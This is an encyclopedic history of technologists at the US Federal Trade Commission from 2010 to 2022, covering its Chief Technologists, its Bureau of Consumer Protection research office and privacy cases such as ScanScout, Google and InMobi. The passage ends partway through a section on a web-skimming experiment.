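# Technologists at the US Federal Trade Commission before the Office of Technology, 2010–2022

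## How the FTC works and why it hired technologists

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. Lawyers and economists do most of its work. In 2009 it began to hire technical specialists, at first one at a time, to help investigate technology companies. In November 2010 it announced the post of Chief Technologist, a senior adviser to the agency's chair. From 2012, the bureau that handles fraud and privacy built its own small technical team. An agency-wide Office of Technology took over much of this work in 2023.

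### The commission, its chair and its bureaus

Five commissioners lead the FTC. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them for staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove them, according to *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Gibson Dunn.

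The president also designates one of the five commissioners as chair. The chair decides cases with the other commissioners but runs the agency alone. Under the FTC's rules, the chair is its "executive and administrative head" (Lexaris). A 1950 reorganization plan gave the chair the power to appoint and supervise staff, distribute work among them and spend the agency's money (GovInfo). Only appointments of the heads of major units need the Commission's approval. A chair could therefore appoint a technical adviser without a new law, and a later chair could leave the post empty.

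Staff handle most cases from start to finish. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2013) explained in *Life Amidst the Lawyers*, a talk about his year as Chief Technologist, that staff conduct the investigations and negotiate the settlements under the Commission's authority. They work in three bureaus. The Bureau of Competition enforces antitrust law, for example by challenging mergers that would reduce competition. The Bureau of Consumer Protection handles fraud, advertising, privacy and data security, and its Division of Privacy and Identity Protection did much of the early work on technology companies. The Bureau of Economics supplies analysis for both competition and consumer protection investigations, as the chapter *The Federal Trade Commission's Inner Privacy Struggle* explains.

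### Section 5 and the path to a consent order

Bellovin called the FTC the closest thing the United States has to a general privacy regulator, although Congress has never given it explicit authority over privacy as a whole. Narrower laws cover credit reporting, financial firms and children's data. In other privacy cases, the agency relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices.

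The FTC (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception is usually the easier charge in privacy cases because the FTC does not have to prove an injury. David Vladeck, who directed the Bureau of Consumer Protection from 2009, told the news organisation ProPublica that an unfairness case over Google's Street View project would have required proof of harm that consumers could not avoid, and that "there were questions" about both the harm and whether consumers could have avoided it.

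An investigation normally starts in private. Lawyers in the Bureau of Consumer Protection can send a company a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over documents or objects, give testimony, or answer questions in writing. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they may vote to issue a complaint. The complaint sets out the charges but is not a ruling that the company broke the law.

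At that stage the company can contest the case or settle. If it contests the case, an administrative law judge hears it, and the losing side can appeal to the full Commission. A company that loses there can appeal to a federal court of appeals. (The FTC can also go directly to a federal court for an injunction.) If the company settles, it signs a consent agreement, usually without admitting liability, and gives up its right to judicial review. The Commission puts the proposed consent order on the public record, normally for 30 days of comment, and then decides whether to make it final. A final consent order binds the company's future conduct.

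The order gets much of its force from the penalties for violating it. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, although it can seek penalties under some specific statutes and rules. Once an order is final, a court can impose a civil penalty for each violation of the order, up to $16,000 in 2011. Bellovin noted in 2013 that most companies the FTC had accused over privacy or security had signed such orders.

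### Why these cases need technical evidence

To prove deception, FTC lawyers compare what a company told consumers with what its product did. They can identify the company's claims just by reading carefully, but someone also has to establish how the software behaved, and the company's own description of that behavior may be in dispute.

The case against ScanScout, an advertising network that placed video ads on websites, is a simple example. ScanScout's privacy policy told users that they could opt out of receiving a cookie, a small file that can track a person's browsing, by changing their browser settings. In November 2011, the FTC charged that this claim was false because, from at least April 2007 to September 2009, ScanScout used Flash cookies, which browser settings of the time could not block. A lawyer could not have detected the deception just by reading the policy, because detecting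 it required knowing that there is more than one kind of cookie and checking which kind the company used.

The remedy was technical as well. ScanScout had to put a notice on its home page with a link to a working opt-out that lasted at least five years. The company could not yet embed such a link in all of its video ads, so the order required it to make reasonable efforts to develop one and to report on its progress. Negotiating those terms required knowing what was feasible. After the comment period, the FTC made the order final by a vote of 4–0.

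A 2012 case against Google depended on how Apple's Safari browser handled cookies. By default, Safari blocked third-party cookies, which come from a site other than the one the user is visiting. Google told Safari users that leaving this setting alone had the same effect as opting out of a Google advertising cookie. The FTC charged that Google then exploited an exception to the setting to place a temporary cookie from its DoubleClick advertising domain. Once Safari had accepted that cookie, it accepted all others from the same domain, including the tracking cookie that Google had said the browser would block. Google was already under a consent order from October 2011, over the launch of its social network Buzz, which barred it from misrepresenting users' control over their information. The FTC could therefore seek a penalty, and Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then a record for violating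 a Commission order.

In data security cases, the technical question is whether a company's precautions were good enough. In its case against the hotel group Wyndham, still before a federal court when Bellovin spoke, the FTC alleged that intruders had broken in three times in less than two years and caused $10.6 million in fraud losses. It charged that Wyndham had failed to use readily available security measures, configured systems poorly and left known security holes open. Lawyers cannot judge on their own whether a measure was readily available or a system was poorly configured.

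Jonathan Mayer, a computer science graduate student at Stanford who did not work for the FTC, was the first to publish the evidence in the Google case. He described the cookies on a blog in 2012, at the same time as an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. The journalist Peter Maass used this as the starting point for a ProPublica investigation of the agency, which eCampus News reprinted as *How a lone grad student scooped the government* (2012). The FTC objected that the word "scooped" rested on supposition, and Mayer also asked for a correction. ProPublica stood by the story and replied that the agency had never claimed to have found the cookies first. Because investigations are confidential, the public record does not establish who knew what and when, but it does show that one student with a good computer could produce the kind of evidence that a record penalty depended on.

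### Technical help before 2011

Before 2011 the FTC drew on outside consultants, including the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, and on a technologist in its privacy division. According to Princeton University's *FTC appoints Princeton computer scientist Felten as chief technologist*, Felten had advised the agency on children's privacy and safety online, and on a proposal for a "do not e-mail" registry like the Do Not Call list for telephone marketing. He was a part-time policy consultant from August 2010. Using consultants gives an agency access to very senior people, but only on the questions it already knows to ask. In 2023 the FTC wrote that it could not "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts".

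The in-house job began with Vladeck, who arrived at the agency in 2009. "We weren't geared up for this battle," he said of his arrival, according to eCampus News. He told *The New York Times* that he would hire technologists to help analyse how online marketers tracked people. Soon afterwards, MediaPost's *FTC Hires Privacy Blogger* identified one of them as Christopher Soghoian, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, who joined the privacy division as a "technical consultant". He was a surprising choice for a law enforcement agency, because in 2006 the FBI had raided his house after he built a tool that printed fake boarding passes to expose a flaw in airport security. He never faced charges. Soghoian had already left the FTC by November 2010, when the journalist Kashmir Hill told this story in a profile quoted by the blogger Dissent (2010) in *FTC Hires Hacker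 to Help With Privacy Issues. It Didn’t Last*.

The ACLU, which later employed Chris Soghoian, credits him as the division's first in-house technologist in the biography on *News & Commentary written by Chris Soghoian*, which names investigations of Facebook, Twitter, Myspace and Netflix. Ashkan Soltani, a privacy and security researcher, was a staff technologist at the FTC between 2010 and 2011, according to the Benton Institute's *Federal Trade Commission Appoints Ashkan Soltani as Chief Technologist*, published when he later returned to the agency. The *Consumer Protection* page of Soltani's personal website lists six FTC cases, including ScanScout, Google Buzz, Facebook, Twitter and Myspace. Facebook, Twitter and Myspace appear in both men's records, which suggests that one technologist took over investigations from the other. Neither man gives details of the tests he ran. Bellovin later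 told an audience that such details are scarce because everything is confidential except what the FTC officially releases.

Security filters on the desktop in the privacy technologist's office blocked important websites and restricted downloads, eCampus News reported. When Soghoian downloaded a tool for inspecting Wi-Fi traffic, his boss told him within minutes that he had set off an alarm and must delete it. The FTC had a few unfiltered computers in locked laboratories, but the technologists found these so inconvenient that they connected their personal laptops to the internet through their own mobile phones. Soghoian in 2010 and Michael Brennan, a part-time successor, in 2011 each had an unfiltered computer delivered, but neither computer was ever connected to the internet.

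The FTC also had few technologists. In mid-2012 it had 1,176 employees, and eCampus News counted one technologist in the privacy division and one in the Division of Financial Practices. The FTC complained about the story at length, but in the complaints that ProPublica answered, it did not dispute this count or the account of the filters. An FTC official had conceded in an interview for the story that there were "some restrictions on the sites we can visit on government computers".

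### The new post of Chief Technologist

In November 2010 the FTC announced that its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, had appointed Felten as the agency's first Chief Technologist. Felten would move from part-time consulting to full-time work in January 2011, on a one-year leave from Princeton. Leibowitz said Felten would add expertise on "high-technology markets and computer security" and contribute to the agency's upcoming online privacy recommendations and privacy enforcement actions.

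When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed Felten's appointment, it pointed out that the FTC had spent a year on public roundtables about technology and privacy and that its report was due within weeks. Felten was a former member of the EFF's board, so its praise was not quite disinterested. But the timing supports the EFF's view that the agency wanted a larger role in privacy and needed someone who could tell its leaders what was technically possible.

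The job covered more than privacy. Princeton University said it extended to consumer protection and antitrust, including mergers between technology companies. Bellovin later said the post was needed because policy decisions often depend on how a technology works, and lawyers and economists are not computer scientists. Leibowitz announced an adviser rather than a department, and the FTC mentioned no staff or budget for the post.

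### Where the technologists sat

The FTC kept the job in the privacy division after creating the new post, and the Bureau of Consumer Protection soon added its own technical team. From 2012, the FTC therefore had technologists in three places.

| Place | Who worked there | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the chair | The Chief Technologist, from January 2011 | Advice to the chair and, on request, to other commissioners |
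| Research office in the Bureau of Consumer Protection | The Mobile Technology Unit from 2012; the Office of Technology Research and Investigation (OTech) from 2015 | Original research and support for investigations |
| Enforcement divisions | Staff technologists, from 2009 | Technical work on the division's own cases |

A technologist's position in the agency determined what they could do. Bellovin, in the chair's office, saw cases from across the agency, including antitrust, but he rarely worked on any of them in depth and had to persuade someone else to act if he wanted something done. A staff technologist in a division worked much more closely with the evidence, but on that division's cases and with whatever equipment the agency allowed. According to the FTC, OTech's technologists both supported investigations and produced "original technical research".

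The boundaries were not strict. Bellovin spent much of his time with the privacy division and trained some of its staff in subjects such as cryptography and security practices. Technologists also worked on competition cases, in the Technology Enforcement Division of the Bureau of Competition. OTech has a similar name to the Office of Technology created in 2023, but it was a unit of one bureau, whereas the Office of Technology serves the whole agency under the Chief Technologist.

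## The Chief Technologists and what they did

The Chief Technologist had the most visible technical job at the FTC but no formal power. The chair appointed the Chief Technologist, who could not vote on Commission decisions, open an investigation or bring a case. When the FTC (2012) announced that Steven Bellovin would succeed Edward Felten, it said only that he would "advise the agency on evolving technology and policy issues".

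In an interview for Talking Points Memo's *FTC's New Chief Technologist*, Bellovin described his job by saying, "Fundamentally, I'm an educator." When a case depended on a technical subject, his role was to understand the technology and explain it to the lawyers. The FTC assigned Neil Chilson, who took the post in 2017, to advise on the agency's own use of technology, the technical side of enforcement, and policy recommendations.

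Chief Technologists could speak in public, but only for themselves. Latanya Sweeney's slides and Lorrie Cranor's blog posts carried disclaimers saying so. Before he started the job, Bellovin wrote on his personal blog that he would post nothing there related to the FTC's work (*I'm Going to Washington*, 2012).

### Who held the post

| Holder | In post | Background | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
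| Edward Felten | January 2011 – August 2012 | Computer scientist, Princeton | Advice on privacy; the hashing argument |
| Steven Bellovin | September 2012 – August 2013 | Network security researcher, Columbia; earlier Bell Labs and AT&T Labs | Advice on cases; staff training |
| *Vacant* | August 2013 – January 2014 | | |
| Latanya Sweeney | January – September 2014 | Data privacy researcher, Harvard | Health data flows, phone tracking, online advertising |
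| Ashkan Soltani | September or November 2014 – December 2015 | Independent privacy researcher; former FTC staff technologist | Enforcement, policy, recruiting |
| Lorrie Cranor | January 2016 – January 2017 | Researcher on usable privacy and security, Carnegie Mellon | Passwords, phone-account hijacking, explaining the InMobi case |
| *Vacant* | January 2017 until Chilson's appointment later that year | | |
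| Neil Chilson (acting) | 2017 – at least 27 March 2018 | Lawyer with a master's degree in computer science; adviser to the acting chair | Informational injury, blockchain |

FTC pages give two different start dates for Soltani. The list of former holders gives September 2014, the month Sweeney left, but another page gives November. The later date would mean another gap of about two months between Chief Technologists. It also fits better with The Hill's *FTC gets new chief technologist*, which reported in December 2015 that he had joined "late last year".

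The dates of Chilson's tenure are less exact. Maureen Ohlhausen, who became acting chair in January 2017, appointed him. He appeared as acting Chief Technologist at an FTC workshop that December and still held the post on 27 March 2018, when he took part in a webinar covered in Next TV's *FTC CTO*. The post was vacant after he left.

### Tech@FTC and the hashing argument

The Chief Technologist's main outlet was a blog, Tech@FTC, which at first ran on an outside host. Felten and then Bellovin wrote it and answered readers' comments themselves. Lawyers and other technologists at the agency later wrote for it too.

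In April 2012 Felten used the blog to dispute the idea that hashing makes personal data anonymous. A hash function turns an input, such as a number or a name, into an output that looks random. The same input always produces the same output, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the input from the output. A company might therefore replace each customer's Social Security number with its hash and believe it had hidden the number.

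Felten explained on the FTC blog why this fails. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most one billion possible numbers. An analyst who has a hash can find the original number without running the function backward, by hashing every possible number until an output matches. Felten estimated that this would take less time than getting a cup of coffee. A computer that calculates five million hashes a second, for example, would get through all the numbers in 200 seconds.

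SHA-1, the hash function Felten used, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible outputs, but at most a billion of them can come from Social Security numbers, so the length of the output does not protect the numbers. Other information about a person makes the search shorter. An analyst who knows the last four digits, for example, has only 100,000 numbers to try. The analyst can also hash all the numbers in advance and build an index. At 20 bytes for each hash and 4 for each number, the index would take about 24 gigabytes, and finding the number behind a hash would be almost instant.

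One reader objected that companies can add a "salt", a random value that they hash together with the number. Felten replied that this would work if the salt was random and stayed secret. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky pointed out that companies normally store a salt in the open, next to the hash. A salt makes a ready-made index useless, but an analyst who can see the salt can still try all billion numbers. Felten agreed that "salt" was the wrong word. The company has to hash the number with a secret value and protect that value.

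Peter Swire, a privacy scholar, asked whether such a secret might at least stop a company's own employees from identifying people. Felten thought a simpler answer was that employees who should not see a Social Security number do not need to see its hash either.

The argument bears on Section 5 because a company that calls its data anonymous is making a claim to consumers. In July 2024, staff of the new Office of Technology and the Bureau of Consumer Protection returned to Felten's post on the FTC blog. They noted that a computer could now reverse the hash of a Social Security number in seconds, and connected his warning to later cases. One was the 2015 case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers by the hashed identifiers of their phones. Nomi could follow a shopper without reversing the hash, because the same phone produced the same hash on every visit. The deception charge, however, concerned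 Nomi's promises about opting out. In another case, the FTC alleged that the counseling service BetterHelp sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. A company that already holds a list of addresses can do this by hashing them and looking for matches. The staff presented Felten's post as an early warning that companies had ignored, which is not evidence that it led to either case.

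### InMobi: from Wi-Fi signals to a deception charge

The 2016 case against InMobi, a Singapore-based advertising company, shows how a technical finding becomes a legal claim. InMobi gave app developers code that displayed ads in their apps, and its network had reached more than one billion devices. It sold advertisers ads targeted to people based on where they were or where they had been over the previous two months.

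Android and iOS let an app read a phone's location only if the user gives permission. According to the FTC, InMobi found a way to locate users who refused. It collected locations and the identifiers of nearby Wi-Fi networks from the phones of users who had agreed, and used them to build a database of where each network was. When another user refused permission, InMobi's code could still read the identifier of the Wi-Fi network the phone was using and, on Android, often those of other networks in range. InMobi looked these up in its database to infer where the phone was. It did this until December 2015, even when users had turned off location services for the whole device.

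Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Settles with Major Ad Platform for Deceptive Location Tracking via Wi-Fi* pointed out that companies had long used Wi-Fi to infer location, and that a 2014 report had documented InMobi doing so. The practice was deceptive because InMobi had said in its guides for app developers that it tracked location only when the app had access to the phone's location function and the consumer had opted in. Many developers then told their users, in privacy policies, that they could control location tracking through their phone's settings.

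This gave the FTC what it needed for a deception charge. InMobi's statement was false, consumers had no reason to doubt it, and it was material because the truth could have changed their decision to install or use an app. Although InMobi had made the statement to other businesses, it misled consumers.

The FTC could not fine InMobi for a first violation of Section 5, so it fined the company under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data. Thousands of developers had ticked a box to tell InMobi that their apps were for children under 13. InMobi still tracked location in those apps, typically every 30 seconds while a child was using one. The settlement set a penalty of $4 million, which the FTC reduced to $950,000 because of the company's finances. InMobi also had to delete the data it had collected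 from children, get express consent before collecting anyone's location, and have its privacy program independently audited every two years for 20 years.

Cranor's visible part in the case as Chief Technologist came after the settlement. InMobi had stopped the tracking when the FTC began asking questions in December 2015, a month before she took up the post. In August 2016, two months after the settlement, *A deep dive into mobile app location privacy following the InMobi settlement* (Sannappa and Cranor, 2016) explained the method to a technical audience. Nithan Sannappa worked on the case in the Bureau of Consumer Protection. In passages quoted by the security company Pindrop, he and Cranor advised developers to consider contract terms that would stop advertising networks from circumventing users' choices. This advice could reach many more companies than the order, which bound only InMobi.

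### Sweeney on data flows and advertising

Sweeney was already known for showing how little information it takes to identify someone. According to MediaPost, she found in a 2000 study that gender, birthdate and ZIP code were enough to identify 87% of the population. When she was appointed, the advertising industry was arguing that it could protect privacy by removing identifying details from the data it collected. MediaPost saw her appointment as a sign that the FTC was interested in the limits of that approach, but noted that a Chief Technologist would not necessarily set policy.

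At the FTC she concentrated on showing people where their data went. She gave a hallway demonstration at a February 2014 seminar on shops that track customers' phones, according to the agenda for the FTC's *Mobile Device Tracking* (2014). A Tech@FTC post from the same period explained that anyone can follow a phone's owner around a shop by setting up sensors to record the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals the phone sends out.

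In May she turned to health data. Her slides for the FTC traced patients' information from doctors and hospitals to employers' wellness programs, life insurers and law firms. The federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers the relationship between doctor and patient, but many organizations that later receive the data fall outside it, according to a LexBlog account of the seminar.

Sweeney also brought in four summer research fellows. She and one of them, Jinyan Zang, studied how automated systems choose which ads appear on which websites. Sweeney and Zang (2014) started from the idea that whether an ad is appropriate depends on the publication it appears in, and asked how appropriate an ad is likely to be when a system picks it by analyzing data. They weren't accusing any company of wrongdoing, and the FTC's lawyers would have had little reason to take up the question during a case.

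### Cranor on passwords and hijacked phones

In her best-known post for the FTC, Cranor (2016) argued that making people change their passwords every few months often does little good and can do harm. The practice is standard security advice, and many organizations require it to lock out anyone who has stolen a password.

Her main evidence was a study by researchers at the University of North Carolina, who obtained hashed passwords from more than 10,000 closed university accounts. The account owners had been required to change their passwords every three months. After cracking many of the passwords, the researchers tested on 7,752 accounts whether knowing an old password helped them guess the next one. For 17% of the accounts, they needed fewer than five guesses. An attacker who had also stolen the file of hashed passwords could find the current password for 41% of the accounts within three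 seconds each. The attack uses the guessing method Felten had described, but knowing the old password narrows the search because people make predictable changes, such as adding one to a number or replacing an S with a dollar sign.

Cranor acknowledged that nobody had yet run a controlled study of how such rules affect behavior. She still advised people to change a password that someone might have stolen. She also wrote more broadly about how the FTC judges data security: "What was reasonable in 2006 may not be reasonable in 2016." A company could not defend its precautions just by showing that they had once been standard.

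The FTC itself was giving the old advice to change passwords often. Bisson's *Password changes for the sake of it don’t improve security* describes how Cranor saw this advice in a tweet from the agency and asked its social media staff why they were giving it.

Cranor (2016) wrote *Your mobile phone account could be hijacked by an identity thief* after a thief used a fake ID, with Cranor's name and the thief's photo, to get two new iPhones on her account at a shop in Ohio. Her own phones stopped working. She checked the FTC's records to see how common this was. In January 2013, the agency received 1,038 reports of thieves taking over a phone account or opening one in someone else's name. In January 2016, it received 2,658, and their share of all identity theft reports had risen from 3.2% to 6.3%. These figures show a trend but not the size of the problem, because fewer than 1% of identity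 theft victims report the crime to the FTC.

The greater danger was to bank accounts, because many banks confirm a customer's identity by texting a code to their phone, and a thief who takes over the number receives the code. Cranor asked the major carriers what customers could do and passed on their advice to set a PIN. But she argued that the carriers were better placed than customers to prevent the fraud and should check identity properly in every shop that sold their phones.

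### Chilson on injury and blockchain

Chilson's main project was closer to law and economics. Ohlhausen put Chilson in charge of the agency's work on "informational" harms. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury, and it is often hard to say what that injury is when a company misuses or loses someone's data. The FTC (2017) opened a workshop on the subject that December by arguing that government does the most good when it addresses actual or likely substantial injuries rather than trivial or hypothetical ones. WSGR Data Advisor (2018) reported that the aim was to guide how the agency would apply the injury test.

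Chilson moderated one of the panels with Maneesha Mithal, who headed the privacy division. The questions on the FTC agenda included whether a risk of injury should count in the same way as an injury that has already happened, and how much the sensitivity of the data should matter. Technical knowledge helps answer parts of these questions, such as how likely someone is to misuse stolen data, but it cannot settle how much risk the law should tolerate.

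On 16 March 2018 Chilson wrote on the FTC blog that the agency had already created a blockchain working group, in a post titled "It's time for a FTC Blockchain Working Group". CoinDesk's *US Trade Regulator Launches Blockchain Working Group* (2018) also reported that the group had been formed. The group was to share expertise inside the agency, coordinate work on cases, and consider how cryptocurrencies might affect the FTC. The agency had that day announced a lawsuit over referral schemes that used bitcoin. Chilson expected more old frauds in new forms, but he also worried that established companies might use regulation to hold back new competitors.

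### An insider after five researchers

Chilson came to the job by a different route from his predecessors. He had been a telecommunications lawyer and then Ohlhausen's principal adviser on technology, privacy and data security. He already knew the legal tests and how the agency worked. He also had the chair's confidence and access to the chair from the start, which an adviser with no formal power depends on heavily. His legal training was arguably more useful than a doctorate in cryptography for a project about the meaning of "substantial injury".

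The earlier Chief Technologists had done original research. Sweeney and Cranor could draw on years of work in their fields, and Felten could explain a mathematical point and then defend it in public against other experts. Most of them also had a university post to return to, which made it easier to disagree with the agency. A chair's former aide is less likely to disagree. But Soltani was not a professor and had worked at the FTC before, and all the researchers, like the former aide, owed their appointments to the chair.

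At the March 2018 webinar, Chilson said, speaking for himself, that the FTC could enforce net neutrality without a "granular, micromanaging" level of technical detail, because it looks at the effects of a practice. An earlier FTC post on Tech@FTC argued similarly that the agency focuses on outcomes, has technologists on its staff, and hires outside experts when it needs more. This approach is reasonable for an agency that mostly brings cases and does not write detailed rules, but the InMobi case shows its risk. An ad based on location looks the same whether or not the user agreed to share that location, so the FTC could prove deception only by finding out exactly how the software worked.

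### The cost of short terms

The first five Chief Technologists stayed for about 14 months on average. Short terms made it possible to hire them, because few senior researchers would have given up a permanent post for a government job with no staff or budget of its own. Felten and Cranor took leave from their universities, and Bellovin announced before he started that he would return to academic work in a year. Each new Chief Technologist also brought a different specialty, from network security to the ways people use passwords.

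The drawback of short terms was that cases and orders far outlasted them. The InMobi investigation began under Soltani and ended under Cranor, and the audits of InMobi's privacy program were to run for 20 years. A new Chief Technologist needed time to learn the law and the agency, and then had only months left to use that knowledge. Nobody held the post between Bellovin's departure in August 2013 and Sweeney's arrival in January 2014.

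The FTC had some ways to limit the damage when a Chief Technologist left. Felten continued to advise it as a consultant after returning to Princeton, and Soltani recruited technologists who could stay longer and helped to found OTech. Permanent staff could carry on an investigation, but they could not replace the Chief Technologist as the chair's adviser. *Standalone FTC tech bureau seen as good idea, but experts spot pitfalls* (Miller, 2018) reported that in May 2018 Terrell McSweeny, a former commissioner, called for a freestanding Bureau of Technology.

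The Tech@FTC blog also depended on having a Chief Technologist in office. In a copy archived in December 2020, the newest entry was still from April 2018, about a settlement with Uber.

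## The research and investigation office in the Bureau of Consumer Protection

The Bureau of Consumer Protection had its own technical team from 2012 to 2023. The Chief Technologists changed over that period, but some members of the team stayed for years. Christina Yeung was writing about its research in 2015 and still presenting papers for it in 2021. The team published studies, helped the bureau's lawyers with investigations and kept in touch with researchers outside government. The studies make up most of its publicly visible work because investigations are confidential.

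### From the Mobile Technology Unit to OTech

The bureau set up the Mobile Technology Unit in 2012 in response to the spread of smartphones. Its job was to develop tools and techniques for protecting people who shopped and used apps on their phones, as Weiss (2015) reported in *FTC Expands Its Technology Investigations Office to Protect Consumers*. On 23 March 2015 Jessica Rich, the bureau's director, announced a successor, the Office of Technology Research and Investigation. The FTC first shortened the name to OTRI and later to OTech.

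OTech could study almost any consumer technology. The FTC listed topics including privacy, data security, connected cars, smart homes, new payment methods, big data, the Internet of Things (everyday devices that connect to the internet) and algorithmic transparency (whether people can find out how automated systems make decisions). Kristin Cohen, who had run the Mobile Technology Unit, took charge of the new office.

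Ashkan Soltani, then Chief Technologist, announced the new jobs. Recent graduates would serve two years as technology policy fellows, advising the bureau's lawyers and investigators and designing research projects. A research coordinator would manage the projects and help turn their findings into policy. OTech would also take technical interns, and it later looked for PhD students for these internships. Fellows and interns would bring recent training, but the office would have to keep replacing them.

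Lawyers worked in the office alongside the technologists. By April 2018, Dan Salsburg was its chief counsel and acting chief, according to an archived FTC page (2018). Joseph Calandrino, a computer scientist, became its research director.

### What children's and health apps sent

The Mobile Technology Unit's largest published study compared the disclosures made to parents about children's apps with what the apps did. FTC staff had read the store pages of 400 apps for a report in February 2012 and found that only 16% linked to a privacy policy or similar document. When they repeated the survey that summer, they also downloaded the apps and recorded the data the apps sent.

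For the FTC's *Mobile Apps for Kids* (2012), staff searched for "kids" in the Apple and Google app stores, collected the first 480 results from each, and chose 200 from each at random. Of these 400 apps, 235 (59%) sent a device ID, a code that identifies a particular phone or tablet. Most of the 235 sent it to advertising networks, analytics companies or other third parties. Only 81 of the 400 apps (20%) gave parents any information about privacy.

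A company can use a device ID to combine data from different apps, even though the ID does not contain a child's name. One advertising network received data from 31 of the apps. Two sent the device's location, and the other 29 sent details such as the app's name and how long someone had used it. All 31 also sent the device ID, so the network could have combined the location with its other data about that device. Staff did not ask the companies whether they did this.

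Some of the apps' statements were false. One app told users that it did not share their information with third parties, but it sent their device ID, location and phone number to several advertising networks. Ten of the 24 apps that claimed to contain no advertising did contain it.

The survey probably missed some sharing. Staff tested each app once, in one place and over Wi-Fi, so they could not detect data that an app sent only when the phone moved or used a cellular network. They did not decide whether any app had broken the law, but they announced in the report that they were opening several nonpublic investigations.

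OTech repeated the survey in 2015 and found that 45% of 364 apps linked directly to a privacy policy, up from 20%. Next TV reported that Cohen and Yeung described this as a glass both half full and half empty. The FTC's reasons for the rise included a 2013 update to the federal children's privacy rule and Apple's requirement that apps in its "Kids" category link to a policy, according to the law firm ZwillGen. According to the FTC's *Appendix 1* (2015), staff took the first 200 results from each store and then excluded 36 apps, whereas in 2012 they had chosen at random from the first 480. If apps near the top of the results are more likely to have a privacy policy, this change in sampling could account for part of the increase.

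The Mobile Technology Unit used a similar method to test 12 free health apps, two of which worked with wearable devices. Jared Ho, a lawyer in the unit, presented the results in May 2014 at the seminar where Latanya Sweeney spoke about health data. The apps sent data to their developers and to 76 third parties, according to the transcript published by the FTC (2014). Of these third parties, 22 received details such as exercise, diet, searches about symptoms, or location. One advertising company received the same identifiers from four apps, and at least one of those apps also sent it keywords such as "ovulation" and "pregnancy".

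Ho called the study a snapshot. It covered one device and only the data that apps sent while someone was using them. Staff did not read the apps' privacy policies, so the results could not support a deception charge on their own.

### Protection against fake emails

OTech's 2017 study of email needed no test accounts or special equipment, because businesses publish the relevant settings. Email's design lets a sender put a false address in the "from" line, which helps criminals pose as a bank or a shop. A system called SPF lets a business publish a list of the servers that send its email, so that receiving servers can check where a message came from. A second system, DMARC, lets the business tell those receiving servers to reject messages that fail the check, put them in the junk folder, or take no particular action.

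In July 2016 OTech looked up the email authentication settings of 569 businesses with popular websites. It published the results in the FTC's *Businesses Can Help Stop Phishing and Protect their Brands Using Email Authentication* (2017). SPF was used by 489 of the businesses (86%), but only 43 of those 489 (9%) told other servers to reject messages that failed the check, and 320 did not use DMARC.

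The report's introduction overstated the problem. According to the introduction, fewer than 10% of the businesses with DMARC used the strictest setting, but the figures later in the report are 43 out of 168, or about a quarter. Businesses also had good reason to be cautious, because many pay other companies to send email for them, and a business that turns on the strictest setting too early may block its own messages.

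The study found that less popular websites were less likely to use these protections, so OTech next examined the companies that host small businesses' websites. The FTC's *Do Web Hosts Protect Their Small Business Customers* found that some hosting services could leave their customers vulnerable to being used in phishing scams.

### Fake customers on a paste site

In 2017 OTech leaked data on about 100 invented customers to find out what criminals do with such data. Each customer had a name, an address, a phone number, an email account, a password, and a card number, online payment account or Bitcoin wallet. To limit what thieves could gain, OTech made most of the passwords wrong and protected the other accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The cards held little or no money.

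For a week OTech watched the accounts without publishing anything, and recorded one attempt to get into them. On 27 April it posted the data on a paste site, a website where anyone can publish text and criminals share stolen passwords. The first attempt to use the data came an hour and a half later. In the following week, OTech recorded 119 attempts to log in to an account or charge a card.

This was less than OTech had expected, so on 4 May it posted the same customer data again. Rouge, Yeung and colleagues (2020) explain in *Checkout Checkup* that they had first studied the code of a Twitter bot that searches paste sites for leaked data, and reformatted the list so that such programs would be more likely to detect it. The bot tweeted about the second posting. Someone tried to use the data nine minutes after it was posted, and there were 1,108 attempts over the next week.

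In *Tracking the Use of Leaked Consumer Data*, Yeung and Salsburg reported attempted card charges totaling $12,825.53. The largest was $2,697.75 at a clothing website. Most were for less than $10, and Yeung suggested that thieves were checking whether the cards worked. Other attempted purchases included pizza, hotel rooms and online dating.

The results are good evidence that criminals watch paste sites and act fast. The quiet week beforehand makes it unlikely that the attempts were random guesses. At an FTC workshop in May 2017, Salsburg said that email and payment companies could monitor the same sites and suspend affected accounts before thieves reach them. He also urged shops to limit repeated purchases, because one thief had tried to buy the same item with 22 different payment methods in a row.

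The nine-minute figure applies only to the first attempt after OTech had made the data easier for a bot to find. Without that help, the first attempt took ten times as long. The first charge to a card came three days after the first posting.

The study is much weaker evidence about how much harm a breach causes. Nobody lost money, and the total depends partly on the cards not working properly. Yeung noted that one thief tried the same purchase several times. If the first attempt had succeeded, the thief might have stopped or gone on to buy something more expensive. Some shops also made small test charges before charging the full price, which made the total too low. Two large charges accounted for about a third of the total, so an average loss per customer would mean little.

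Salsburg also said, correctly, that two-factor authentication had kept thieves out, but OTech had no accounts with a working password and no second check for comparison, so it could not measure how much the second check helped. More importantly, stolen data does not always end up on a paste site. Thieves who break into a company may keep the data or sell it privately, and they may behave differently from people who find it on a public website.

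### Fifty infected shops

OTech next ran an experiment on such thieves. In web skimming, an attacker adds code to a shop's website that copies customers' card details as they type them. Customers notice nothing, and their purchases usually go through.

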